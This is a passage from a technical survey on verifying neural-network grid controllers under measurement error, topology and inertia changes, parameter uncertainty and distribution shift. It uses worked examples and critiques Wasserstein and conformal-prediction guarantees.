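So far, the network's input has been the true load $x$. In operation, the network receives a measurement $z=x+e$, where $e$ is the measurement error. A faulty meter can report a value inside the operating set when the true load is outside it, so checking that the measurement is in the set does not guarantee that the true load is.

A wrong measurement can lead to violations even when the measured load $z$ and the actual load $x$ are both inside the operating set. The proof uses the same load as the network's input and in the grid equations, so the certificate doesn't cover cases where the network responds to $z$ while the grid has to serve $x$.

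On the two-bus grid, suppose that the expensive generator can supply at most 0.5 pu. With correct measurements, it never has to supply more than 0.45 pu, so a verifier can certify the limit for all loads from 0.5 to 1.2 pu. If the load then jumps from 0.65 to 1.2 pu but the network still receives the old value, it leaves the cheap generator at 0.65 pu, and the expensive one has to supply 0.55 pu. The expensive generator is then over its limit, even though both loads are inside the operating set and the certificate is correct.

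Some properties hold for every measurement inside the set, even a wrong one. For example, a limit on the neural network's own output, such as the setting of the cheap generator, depends only on the input the network receives. Line flows, load-bus voltages and the output of the slack generator also depend on the true load, so limits on them may fail when the measured load is wrong.

For these properties, a verifier can treat the error $e$ as an additional input. It passes $x+e$ to the network and $x$ to the grid equations, and proves that the margin is positive for every $x$ in $C$ and every error up to a limit $\varepsilon_i$ for each load $i$. In the two-bus example, this proof succeeds for errors below 0.5 pu. Including the error doubles the number of input variables, so the bounds will be looser on a large grid.

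The operator must also allow for the error when checking the measurement. If a load's range is 60% to 100% and the error is at most 2 percentage points, a measurement between 62% and 98% guarantees that the true load is in range. Let $C_\varepsilon$ be the box after this reduction. A violation then requires either a measurement outside $C_\varepsilon$ or an error above its limit, so

$$\Pr(\text{violation})\ \le\ \Pr(z\notin C_\varepsilon)+\Pr(|e_i|>\varepsilon_i\text{ for some }i).$$

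A delayed measurement has an error equal to the change in load since the meter took its reading. In the US utility's data, 90% of the loads changed by less than 8% of their daily maximum in any half-hour. If the 118-bus grid behaved the same way, about ten of its 99 loads would change by more than that, so an error limit of 8% would not be enough for data half an hour old. More recent data would allow a tighter limit, but a large load that switches on suddenly can exceed that limit within seconds.

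The local certificates that Franco and colleagues studied serve a similar purpose for security classifiers. If the classifier gives the same label to every input within $\varepsilon$ of the measurement, and the measurement error is at most $\varepsilon$, then it gives the true state that label too. The label can still be wrong. In their tests on traffic signs, requiring a small certified distance removed about 75% of the misclassified images and about 11% of the correctly classified ones. It is unknown whether grid classifiers would show the same pattern.

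Deliberate tampering is harder to handle, because an attacker can make the error as large as the range of plausible values allows. The verifier would then have to prove the property for every pair of true and reported loads in $C$. On the two-bus grid, this is impossible for the expensive generator, because an attacker who reports 0.5 pu when the true load is 1.2 pu forces it to supply 0.7 pu, above its limit of 0.5 pu.

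## When the grid itself changes

A certificate can fail after a change in the grid itself, even if every load is inside the operating set and measured correctly. A measurement error, by contrast, makes the controller respond to a load the grid doesn't have.

### An outage and a loss of inertia

Suppose a dispatch network sends 160 megawatts from one bus to another over two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 megawatts. Each line carries 80 megawatts, so a verifier can prove a margin of 20 megawatts. If one line trips, the other has to carry all 160 megawatts, which is 60 above its rating. The loads haven't changed, so the network's output doesn't change either, and a check that the loads are in the operating set still passes.

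This dispatch would have failed verification if the outage had been included. The limit would then have been 100 megawatts, half of what the two lines can carry together. Any dispatch that follows the N-1 rule leaves the other half unused, whether or not a learned controller chose it.

A feedback controller can fail in the same way when inertia falls. Take one generator with inertia $M$ in seconds, damping $D$, and a controller that measures the frequency every 0.5 seconds and withdraws the power $K\omega$. If $D+K=20$, the frequency deviation changes from one measurement to the next approximately as

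$$\omega_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac{0.5\times20}{M}\Big)\omega_t=\Big(1-\frac{10}{M}\Big)\omega_t .$$

With $M=8$, the factor is −0.25. The deviation changes sign at each step but quickly shrinks toward zero, and $V=\omega^2$ proves this for every starting frequency. With $M=4$, as might happen after half of the spinning generators shut down, the factor is −1.5. A deviation of 0.1 hertz grows to about 0.76 hertz in five steps, or 2.5 seconds. The controller and starting frequency are the same in both cases, but the proof holds only for $M$ above 5.

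Sampling causes this failure. If the controller acted continuously, the Lyapunov argument for a single generator would work for any positive inertia.

To cover such changes, a verifier has to prove

$$h(x,p)>0\quad\text{for all }x\in C\text{ and all }p\in P,$$

where $p$ describes the topology and parameters of the grid and $P$ is the set of grids that the certificate covers. The methods below differ mainly in how they represent $P$.

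### One certificate per topology

The simplest method is to list the topologies and repeat the proof for each. The table shows how many topologies the 118-bus grid has, counting both line and generator outages, and how long the proofs would take on one machine at 100 seconds per proof.

| Elements out of service | Topologies | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One (N-1) | 240 | 6.7 hours |
| Two (N-2) | 28,680 | 33 days |
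| Three (N-3) | 2,275,280 | 7.2 years |

The proofs are independent, so they can run in parallel, but proving a full N-2 list still takes about 120 times as much computation as N-1. For generator outages, the proof also has to include a rule for which other units replace the lost power.

In the DC model, a shortcut makes line outages much cheaper. If line $\ell$ trips, the flow on line $k$ becomes

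$$f_k'=f_k+D_{k\ell}f_\ell ,$$

where $D_{k\ell}$ is a constant called a line outage distribution factor. For the two parallel lines it equals 1, which gives $80+80=160$ megawatts. A verifier can add all the flows after an outage as one linear layer. The 118-bus grid has 177 lines whose loss doesn't split it, so this layer has $177\times185=32{,}745$ outputs. Covering pairs of lines would take about three million.

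No such formula is exact for AC power flow, and most dispatch networks do not take the topology as an input. According to *Loop-OPF* (2026), existing methods are largely tied to the topology and line parameters of their training data, so they cannot handle even a small change in the limit of one congested line. The paper proposes a neural network that adapts to new topologies.

Other designs rely on the network generalising to changed grids. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) gives its network the DC-OPF solution as input, so an outage affects the network's output only by changing that solution. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tests a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring buses and can therefore run on any topology. When the network was trained only on intact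 grids, the cost of its solutions for grids with an outage stayed within 3% of the optimum on two data sets, but the gap was 6.9% on a 118-bus grid from a third. These figures are averages over test cases, and they don't show whether the dispatch respects the limits.

*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* comes closer to a certificate for each outage. It uses the fact that losing a line has the same effect on the AC equations as adding certain power injections at the line's two ends. These injections depend on the unknown voltages, so the method finds them by repetition:

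$$v_{t+1}=F\big(c+\delta_\ell(v_t)\big).$$

$F$ is a neural network trained only on the intact grid, $c$ contains the specified injections and voltages, and $\delta_\ell$ is the correction for the loss of line $\ell$. The iteration contracts if $4|y_\ell|L_\ell<1$, where $y_\ell$ is the line's admittance and $L_\ell$ is a proved bound on how strongly the network's output responds to injections at the line's ends. Checking this condition requires solving one semidefinite program per line, without retraining the network.

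On the 118-bus grid, 174 of the 177 lines met the contraction condition, and the iteration also converged in tests for the other three. Convergence also requires the voltages to stay in the region where the contraction holds. The researchers conclude that they do, but the comparison they report does not establish the inequality in their theorem. Even a complete proof would guarantee only that the iteration converges, and the answer could still be inaccurate or violate a limit. Errors were noticeably larger for some of the lines with the weakest contraction. The researchers leave outages of several lines to future work.

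### Line status as a discrete variable

A verifier can also treat the outage as part of the search. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* did this in 2023 for N-1 DC-OPF by giving each line $k$ a status $s_k$, which is 1 if the line is in service and 0 if it is not. With a large constant $H$, the constraints are

$$|f_k-B_k\Delta\theta_k|\le H(1-s_k),\qquad |f_k|\le H s_k,\qquad \sum_k s_k\ge m-1 ,$$

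where $B_k$ is the line constant, $\Delta\theta_k$ the angle difference between the line's ends, and $m$ the number of lines. If $s_k=1$, the flow obeys the DC equation. If $s_k=0$, the flow is zero and the angles are free. The solver looks for the load and the outage that together give the smallest margin.

The only test was on the four-bus grid, which has four lines. The researchers trained the network on loads from 0 to 2 pu but verified it only for 0 to 0.1 pu. They chose that range so that verification would succeed for some versions of the relaxed problem, in which a status can take any value between 0 and 1. Gurobi solved the exact problem in about 21 milliseconds and proved all six versions, which differed in their line limits. Solving the relaxed problem proved only the two versions with the loosest limits.

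The relaxation is weak because all four lines can have a status of 0.75 at once. That satisfies the N-1 constraint but lets each flow differ from the DC equation by up to $H/4$. Branching on the statuses would remove this error and require only five cases on the four-line grid, but the researchers did not add this branching to α,β-CROWN's own search.

Moving from N-1 to N-2 only requires replacing $m-1$ with $m-2$. The formulation stays the same size, but the number of line combinations on the 118-bus grid rises from 187 to 17,392. Branch and bound can skip most of them if it can rule out many at once, which requires much tighter bounds than the 2023 relaxation gave.

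This encoding can also leave outages out of the proof without warning. Nine of the 186 lines on the 118-bus grid are critical, meaning that losing one cuts off part of the grid. Power usually can't balance on both sides of the cut, so the constraints have no solution and the solver skips the case. It may then report a positive margin that covers only the remaining outages and excludes, for example, one that disconnects a town. Engineers need to list these lines and treat them separately.

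### Line parameters as bounded inputs

Existing verifiers can handle changes smaller than an outage more easily. A line's resistance varies with its temperature, and the constants in an operator's database may be slightly wrong. A verifier can treat each uncertain constant as an extra input with lower and upper bounds.

In the example with two parallel lines, the flow divides in proportion to the line constants. If each constant may be off by 1%, the more heavily loaded line carries at most

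$$160\times\frac{1.01}{1.01+0.99}=80.8\ \text{megawatts}.$$

With errors of 10% in the line constants, the maximum is 88 megawatts, and it reaches the limit of 100 only when the errors are 25%. The dispatch therefore tolerates large errors in these constants but not an outage.

AC proofs become harder when the line constants are also inputs. Separate ranges for the two constants of each line would add 372 inputs to the 198 load inputs of the 118-bus grid. Multiplying the voltages by the admittance matrix also stops being linear, because each term is now a product of two variables and has to be bounded with McCormick planes. For a line constant of 10 pu with an error of up to 1% and a voltage difference that varies by 0.1 pu, the gap between the upper and lower planes at the centre of the ranges is 0.01 pu. With an error of up to 10%, the gap is 0.1 pu.

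Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to graph neural networks that predict power-flow solutions in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*. They proved that predicted voltages stay within limits such as 0.94 to 1.06 pu when power injections change slightly, first with exact line constants and then with a 1% error in those constants. The table shows the share of predictions they could verify and the time per case when injections also varied by 1%.

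| Grid | Exact constants | Time | 1% error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-bus | 82.7% | 5.1 s | 82.5% | 5.8 s |
| 39-bus | 71.7% | 18.5 s | 71.6% | 20.0 s |
| 118-bus | 76.8% | 16.9 s | 76.6% | 21.3 s |

With smaller variations in injections, the line errors did not measurably change the verified share, but verification took 1.2 to 2.9 times as long.

The proofs take little computation partly because of how the study describes uncertainty. Its definition of safety allows each line constant to vary separately, but it builds the input set with a single coefficient for each type of constant, so all susceptances rise or fall together. If the software follows that description, the proofs do not cover an error on one line alone, or a warm line next to a cool one. The same applies to the power injections.

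The property also covers only the predicted voltage, and no power-flow equation links that prediction to the actual voltage on the grid. The small effect of line errors could therefore mean either that real voltages are insensitive to them or that the neural network barely uses the line constants.

These proofs assume a fixed topology, but a line outage would not invalidate all of them. In a three-layer neural network, the prediction for a bus depends only on buses up to three lines away, typically 15 to 35 of the 118. After an outage, a verifier would have to repeat the proof only for buses near the lost line, because all other predictions remain the same. On a real grid, though, an outage can shift flows and voltages much further away. The predictions don't account for these distant effects, so they are less reliable after an outage.

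Tumlin and colleagues also verified a classifier that predicts whether an outage will trigger cascading failures on the 24-bus grid. For changes of 0.005 in the scaled inputs, they proved that the label stays the same in 99 of 100 cases, while the verifier CORA proved this in 86. But the classifier is 81.4% accurate, so many of the certified labels are probably wrong.

### Inertia that varies

Inertia depends on which generators are running, so it can change several times a day. If $M$ in the sampled example always stays between 6 and 12 seconds, the factor $1-10/M$ lies between −0.67 and 0.17, so $V=\omega^2$ falls to at most 44% of its previous value at every step. The proof holds even if $M$ changes between one measurement and the next.

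With more than one state, a separate proof for each level of inertia is not enough. Consider a system with two states that switches between

$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad A_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0\\2&0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

Under either matrix alone, every trajectory converges to zero, but if the system alternates between them, the state can grow by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. A certificate for changing inertia therefore needs either one Lyapunov function that decreases at every inertia level or a limit on how often the inertia changes.

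Srivastava, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and Cortés (2022), in *Learning Invariant Stabilizing Controllers for Frequency Regulation under Variable Inertia*, trained one linear controller to imitate optimal controllers for different sequences of inertia levels. The learned controller is guaranteed to stabilise the system as it switches between these levels, without knowing the current one. They also showed that controllers that use only measurements from their own bus can always achieve this stability. Their simulations used a 12-bus, three-region grid. *Stability-Constrained Learning for Frequency Regulation in Power Grids With Variable Inertia* adds a neural network to the linear controller and keeps the system stable as inertia varies. Feng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Online Event-Triggered Switching for Frequency Control in Power Grids with Variable Inertia*, propose switching online in response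 to events, so that control can adapt to current conditions.

These guarantees come from the structure of the controllers. For a controller without such structure, the verifier can treat inertia as an input that may take a new value at each step. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, give conditions for this that α,β-CROWN can check. Let $g(x,w)$ be the next state when the uncertain quantity has the value $w$ in a set $W$. For every state with $c_1\le V(x)\le c_2$ and every $w$ in $W$, the verifier must show that

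$$V(g(x,w))\le V(x)-\varepsilon ,$$

that $x$ respects the safety limits, and that the next state is still in the box under study. $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ each time, so the state enters the inner set $V\le c_1$ after at most about $(c_2-c_1)/\varepsilon$ steps. A separate argument has to show that trajectories starting in the inner set stay safe and converge.

Each uncertain quantity adds one dimension to the search, which is manageable for a controller with four states. The inner set is harder to find if the change also moves the equilibrium, as a line outage usually does. The trajectories then converge to a set of points instead of a single point, and Serry and colleagues say that finding a first proved region around such a set is an open problem in general.

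Kamal and colleagues' microgrid proof covers a single frequency response model. If that model depends linearly on $1/M$, where $M$ is inertia, their matrix inequality would hold across a whole range of inertia as long as it held at both ends with the same Lyapunov function and weights. With ten uncertain parameters, there would be 1,024 combinations of minimum and maximum values to check.

### Unmodelled dynamics and interacting inverters

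A range of parameters covers errors in a model's constants but not missing equations. For example, most grid models leave out an inverter's fast internal control loops. One way to allow for these loops is to bound their effect by assuming that when the controller requests power $u$, the inverter delivers $u+w$, where $w$ can be any value that satisfies $|w|\le\alpha|u|$.

Junnarkar and colleagues used this description for the uncertain motor of their pendulum, with $\alpha=0.25$. They wrote $w=\alpha\tilde w u$ and gave the verifier $\tilde w$ as an extra input between −1 and 1. The certified area was about a third smaller than in the experiment without this uncertainty, and the computation took more than three times as long. The two experiments certified different properties, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the effect of the uncertainty.

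The bound on $w$ has to hold at every moment, so it cannot account for delays. If the request returns to zero while the inverter is still delivering power, the bound is zero but $w$ is not. Junnarkar and colleagues plan to extend their method to integral quadratic constraints, which can describe how a component responds over time.

A certificate also has to cover simultaneous changes in all the uncertain quantities. In the sampled example, let $D=1$ and $K=19$, and suppose that the power delivered may differ from the request by 25%. The total gain can then reach 24.75. With this higher gain and $M=8$, the factor is −0.55 and the frequency settles. It also settles with the nominal gain and $M=6$. With the higher gain and $M=6$, however, the factor is −1.06 and the deviation grows.

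Inverters can also destabilise each other, even if each works well alone. *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids* (2026) proves a condition that engineers can check line by line. When the voltages at both ends are 1.0 pu, the condition simplifies to

$$\frac{d_e}{b_e}\ \ge\ 2\Big(\frac1{\cos\theta_e}-1\Big).$$

Here $b_e$ is the strength of line $e$ and $\theta_e$ is the angle difference across it. For each inverter, the numbers $d_e$ on the lines connected to it must add up to $1/k_q$, where $k_q$ is the gain with which that inverter adjusts its voltage in response to reactive power.

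The condition therefore depends on the state of the grid as well as the inverters' settings. Suppose two identical lines connect two inverters, with an angle of 20 degrees across them. If one line trips and the power stays the same, the angle rises to about 43 degrees, and the largest gain that passes the test falls by about two thirds. Settings that passed before the outage may fail afterwards, although the grid might still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

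No such theorem supports learned conditions. For the 123-bus microgrid, Han and colleagues collected unstable cases that earlier versions of their conditions had wrongly accepted as stable. The condition trained on four buses accepted 67.4% of these cases.

Han and colleagues point out that earlier learned Lyapunov functions may adapt to new parameters but become invalid after any change in topology. Their own energy function is meant to avoid this, but only for grids built from the same types of component. A grid with a new type of inverter control would fall outside this class, even if its topology were familiar. *Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) describes the same combination of proofs for small grids and samples for large ones. Both use grids from a list of specific structures, so the proofs cover only the small structures on that list.

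### Whether a proof about a model applies to the grid

A certificate establishes that the property holds if the grid obeys the equations with parameters in $P$. Mathematics alone can't show that the physical grid meets this condition, so a proof can't by itself establish how the grid will behave.

When a certificate states the range of topologies and line constants it covers, operators can check whether the circuit breakers' reported positions match one of those topologies and whether measured voltages and flows are consistent with those constants. Simulation studies rely on the same equations and often use only one set of parameters.

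Operators can also measure inertia. When a pumped-storage plant switches off a pump, the grid has a sudden power surplus $\Delta P$, and how fast the frequency first rises gives $M=\Delta P/(d\omega/dt)$. *Practical Power System Inertia Monitoring Based on Pumped Storage Hydropower Operation Signature* (2024) describes a trigger that detects these events in real time. It checks for a local frequency spike, a step in local voltage and a deviation in system frequency, then applies stricter rules to filter out false alarms such as oscillations.

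If a pump's shutdown creates a surplus of 0.01 pu and the frequency rises at 0.00125 pu per second, the estimate is $M = 0.01/0.00125 = 8$ seconds. If the surplus is known to within 5% and the rate to within 10%, the true value lies between 6.9 and 9.3 seconds. A certificate covering 6 to 12 seconds therefore applies, but one for exactly 8 seconds might not.

An inertia estimate describes the grid at the time of measurement. If a large generator trips an hour later, the grid loses inertia at the same moment its frequency is disturbed, before anyone can measure the new value. The range of inertia covered by the certificate therefore has to include the level that would remain after the largest loss the operator plans for.

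The objection applies more strongly to the form of the equations than to their parameters. Operators can test an assumption such as $|w|\le0.25|u|$ against recorded inverter responses. One clear violation refutes the assumption, but a year of records without one supports it only for conditions like that year's.

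## Statistical guarantees when the distribution moves

Some properties, such as the line flows of AC setpoint networks and stability after a large fault, still lack a useful worst-case proof. Engineers can still bound an average or a probability for these properties. These guarantees are based on a distribution of past cases, so a shift in the input distribution can invalidate them even if every input stays inside the operating set.

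### Bounding the rise in average loss

Let $g(x)$ be a loss, for example the size of a limit violation or the cost of a dispatch. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most it can change per unit of change in $x$. Let $P$ be the distribution of past inputs and $Q$ the distribution in service. The Wasserstein distance between them is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn $P$ into $Q$. If this distance is at most $\rho$, then

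$$\mathbb E_Q[g]\ \le\ \mathbb E_P[g]+L\rho .$$

Each new input can be paired with an old one so that the average distance between paired inputs is at most $\rho$. The two losses in a pair differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs, so the average loss changes by at most $L\rho$.

On the two-bus grid, let the loss be the output of the expensive generator, $\max(0,\,d-0.75)$, which has $L=1$. Suppose every past load was 0.6 pu, so the generator never ran. With $\rho=0.1$ pu, the bound on its average output is 0.1 pu. A steady rise in load to 0.7 pu is a shift of exactly this size, but the generator still doesn't run. The worst such shift within the operating set raises one load in six to 1.2 pu and leaves the rest unchanged, for an average output of 0.075 pu. The bound is higher because it uses the steepest slope everywhere, although the loss is flat below 0.75 pu.

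Operators usually care more about how often a limit is broken than about an average loss. A violation indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. One can replace it with a ramp that equals 1 where the margin $h$ is zero or negative, equals 0 where the margin is at least $m$, and is linear in between. If $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L_h$, this gives

$$Q(h\le0)\ \le\ P(h<m)+\frac{L_h\,\rho}{m}.$$

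Suppose that $L_h=1$ and that the margin on a line was below 0.1 pu in 2% of past hours. An average shift of 0.01 pu, or 1 megawatt, then raises the bound to 12%. The increase can be this large if the margin was only just above 0.1 pu in many hours, because the same average shift could then remove all of it in one hour out of ten.

### Lipschitz constants from bound propagation

The crudest way to bound $L$ for a neural network is to multiply the norms of its weight matrices. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, bound the gradient instead. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_n$, the gradient is

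$$J=W_n\Delta_{n-1}W_{n-1}\cdots\Delta_1W_1 ,$$

where each $\Delta_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU and a 0 for every inactive one. The verifier first bounds the input of each ReLU over a box. If that input can't change sign, the entry in $\Delta_i$ is fixed. Otherwise the entry can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the method encloses its product with the gradient of the later layers between two lines. Bound propagation through the whole chain then gives an upper limit on the largest row sum of absolute values in $J$. This is the Lipschitz constant when one measures distance by the largest change in any single input. Splitting the undecided ReLUs tightens the limit.

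The two-bus network computes $\max(0,d)-\max(0,\,d-0.75)$. Its matrices have norms 1 and 2, so the crude bound, their product, is 2. Loads are positive, so the first ReLU is always active and the gradient is $1-\delta$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Bound propagation therefore gives the exact value, $L=1$. For loads between 0.8 and 1.2 pu, the second ReLU is also active, so $L=0$.

The improvement on trained networks is large but may still not be enough. For small boxes around images of handwritten digits, Shi and colleagues reduced the average bound for a three-layer network from 3,257 to 397. With $L=397$, a shift of 0.0025 allows an output to change by about 1. For a six-layer network on colour photographs, the bound fell from 365 million to 1.05 million, which is useless for this purpose. For voltage networks, low-reactance lines can raise $L$ much further.

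Some estimates of $L$ are not bounds. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled values, often gives tight estimates but no formal certificate. Semidefinite and mixed-integer methods give formal bounds but require much more computation. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) presents a faster semidefinite method whose bounds approach the exact gradient when the input region is small. However, a local constant is valid only in its own region, so the Wasserstein bound also has an operating set, which must contain both the old and the new inputs.

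### Assuming or estimating the distance

Before deployment, $\rho$ has to be assumed. After deployment, an operator can estimate it by comparing samples of old and new inputs. With a single input variable, sorting both samples gives the exact distance between them, but with many variables the samples give a poor estimate of the distance between the distributions. Suppose that 99 independent loads are each spread evenly between 60% and 100% of nominal. Even among 10,000 past load patterns, the one closest to a new pattern typically differs from it by about 28 percentage points in at least one load. The measured distance between two samples from the same distribution is therefore at least about 28 points, although the true distance is zero. Correlation between real loads reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

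Once new inputs are available, it is often simpler for the operator to compute the loss for each one and take the average. This works when a formula gives the loss from the inputs. The Wasserstein bound is most useful for planning, before the new inputs exist.

### Shift and verification as one dual problem

*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) treats the Wasserstein bound and neural network verification as the same kind of problem, since the bound involves finding the worst distribution near $P$ and verification involves finding the worst input in a set. In both, any permitted choice of multipliers in the dual problem gives a valid upper bound, as with the $\beta$ multipliers in β-CROWN.

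The connection could produce tighter results than $L\rho$. If all new inputs stay in a set $C$, then for every $\lambda\ge0$

$$\mathbb E_Q[g]\ \le\ \lambda\rho+\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in C}\big(g(x')-\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert\big)\Big].$$

Setting $\lambda=L$ gives the earlier bound. In the two-bus example, $\lambda=0.75$ gives 0.075 pu, which is the exact worst case. A verifier could bound the inner maximum for each past input, but Gokavarapu and colleagues develop only the Lipschitz version.

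They prove that convex relaxations are sound and that the Lipschitz constants of one-input functions can be added when the functions are summed. They run no experiments, and their worked examples involve no trained network, measured data or power grid. The examples are a linear predictor, an operation count for a network with 12,000 weights, and a formula with two terms.

Two of their proofs also have gaps. The main theorem covers predictions that are compared with an outcome, such as whether the grid survived a fault. A classifier that labels every state secure has a constant output, so $L=0$, and the theorem implies that no input shift can increase its error rate. But if the inputs move from secure states to insecure ones just across the boundary, the error rate goes from 0 to 100%. The proof omits the outcome's dependence on the input. The bound holds when the loss depends on the input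 alone, as it does when the power-flow equations determine the violation.

The second gap is in a lemma that derives $L$ from a verifier's upper and lower bounds on the output. Suppose the input ranges from 0 to 1, and the output climbs from 0 to 1 within an interval 0.01 wide and is flat elsewhere. The steepest slope is 100, but the lemma gives $L = 2$. The verifier has to bound the gradient directly, as in the 2022 method.

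### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor the grid equations. It works with any predictor $f$ and a set of $n$ calibration cases that were not part of the training data and whose outcomes are known. One computes the error $|Y_i-f(X_i)|$ in each case and takes the $k$-th smallest as the margin $q$, with $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. For a new case,

$$\Pr\big(|Y-f(X)|\le q\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha ,$$

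provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ errors.

Conformal calibration can extend a surrogate model's certificate to account for the surrogate's prediction error. Suppose a verifier proves that a network never predicts a frequency below 49.3 hertz on its operating set, and calibration against simulations gives an error margin of 0.2 hertz at 95%. If all cases lie in the operating set, the simulated frequency stays at or above 49.1 hertz with a probability of at least 95%. If the calibration used measured outcomes instead, the margin would also include errors in the grid model.

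The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when coverage is poor for one group. Suppose a tool predicts line loading, and 90% of past hours were ordinary and 10% heavily loaded. Its errors were within $q$ in 94% of the ordinary hours and 54% of the heavily loaded ones, which gives 90% coverage overall. If heavily loaded hours become half of all hours, coverage drops to 74%, even though the tool is no less accurate in either group.

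Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that coverage guaranteed at $1-\alpha$ remains at least $1-\alpha-\tau$ after a shift with total variation distance $\tau$. In the example, $\tau=0.4$, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 50%.

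Small changes in many loads can add up to a large total variation distance. If 99 independent, normally distributed loads each rise by a fifth of their standard deviation, the distance is 0.68, and a 90% guarantee drops to 22%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a better bound that counts only shifts in the prediction errors, so a change in loads that doesn't affect the errors doesn't weaken the guarantee. Checking whether the errors have shifted requires outcomes from the new conditions.

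### Reweighted and adaptive versions

If the shift is known, reweighting can restore the full guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration case by how common its input is now relative to before. In the line-loading example, ordinary hours get a weight of 5/9 and heavily loaded ones a weight of 5. The new margin is wider and covers at least 90% of cases under the new mix. The method assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, so a line outage can invalidate the guarantee.

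Reweighting also makes the calibration set effectively smaller, and *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that achieved coverage then varies more. A common estimate of the effective size is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. With 900 ordinary and 100 heavily loaded cases, that is 360 instead of 1,000. The weights are easy to estimate in this example because it has only two groups, but estimating them for a network with 198 inputs is much harder. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this difficulty as a major obstacle to practical use. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses new inputs, without their outcomes, to estimate and reduce the coverage loss.

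The weighted method of Barber and colleagues doesn't require knowledge of the shift. The user fixes the weights in advance, usually with less weight on older cases. The coverage loss is at most

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the original sequence of cases and the sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. Suppose that cases are independent and each weight is 0.99 times the next more recent one. If the distribution changed abruptly $k$ steps ago, the loss is at most $0.99^k$, or 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300. With half-hourly data, 300 steps take about six days. These weights also cap the guarantee. The new case itself accounts for 1% of the total weight, so no finite margin can guarantee more than 99%.

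Barber and colleagues tested the method on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, collected over two and a half years in the late 1990s. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of outcomes, and most of the shortfall came in one long stretch. Weighting raised coverage to 89.0%. Using the same weights to fit the predictor as well gave 89.3% with narrower intervals. When they shuffled the records to remove the drift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 89.9%.

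Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the target after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. After a miss, $\alpha_t$ falls and the next interval is wider. Over $T$ steps, the miss rate differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma},$$

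whatever the data. The result holds even through a line outage, but only as a long-run average. With $\alpha=0.1$ and their step size of $\gamma=0.005$, the limit is $181/T$, so it takes 18,100 hourly outcomes, about two years, to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target. Each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045. Starting from 0.1, the method can therefore miss 23 times in a row before the interval becomes infinite, which on hourly data is almost a whole day of a storm. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds for shorter periods and adapts to the size of the shift.

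The adaptive method also needs to observe each outcome. Operators measure line flows and demand all the time, but to learn whether the grid would have survived a fault, they must run the simulation that a stability surrogate is meant to replace.

### Coverage achieved on grid data

In *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies*, Balaraman, Srinivasan and Sundar (2026) calibrate margins for line loading on a 73-bus test grid with the DC model. After the usual dispatch, an extra optimisation step moves generation just enough to leave room for forecast errors. The margins don't depend on the original schedule, so the same step could also follow a dispatch network. However, the margins rely on generators sharing any imbalance in fixed proportions and on the topology staying the same.

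Margins meant to hold on all 120 lines at once did so in 87.12% of tests for a 90% target and in 95.45% for a 95% target. Separate 90% margins for each line held on all lines at once in only 5.3% of tests. Balaraman and colleagues still used the separate margins for the correction, because the joint margins can leave no feasible dispatch. Across the 132 tests, one overload of less than 0.3% remained, compared with overloads of up to 15% before the correction, and operating costs rose by 1.46% on average. The tests cover only 11 days in July, right after the 10 days used for calibration. They leave distribution shift out of scope.

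Average coverage can hide low coverage for one type of event. In *Data-Driven Generator Transient Prediction for Digital Twin Decision Support* (2026), bands for voltage and frequency together covered 90.17% of held-out test data, against a target of 90%, but coverage was 83.12% for the type of event with the fewest test cases.

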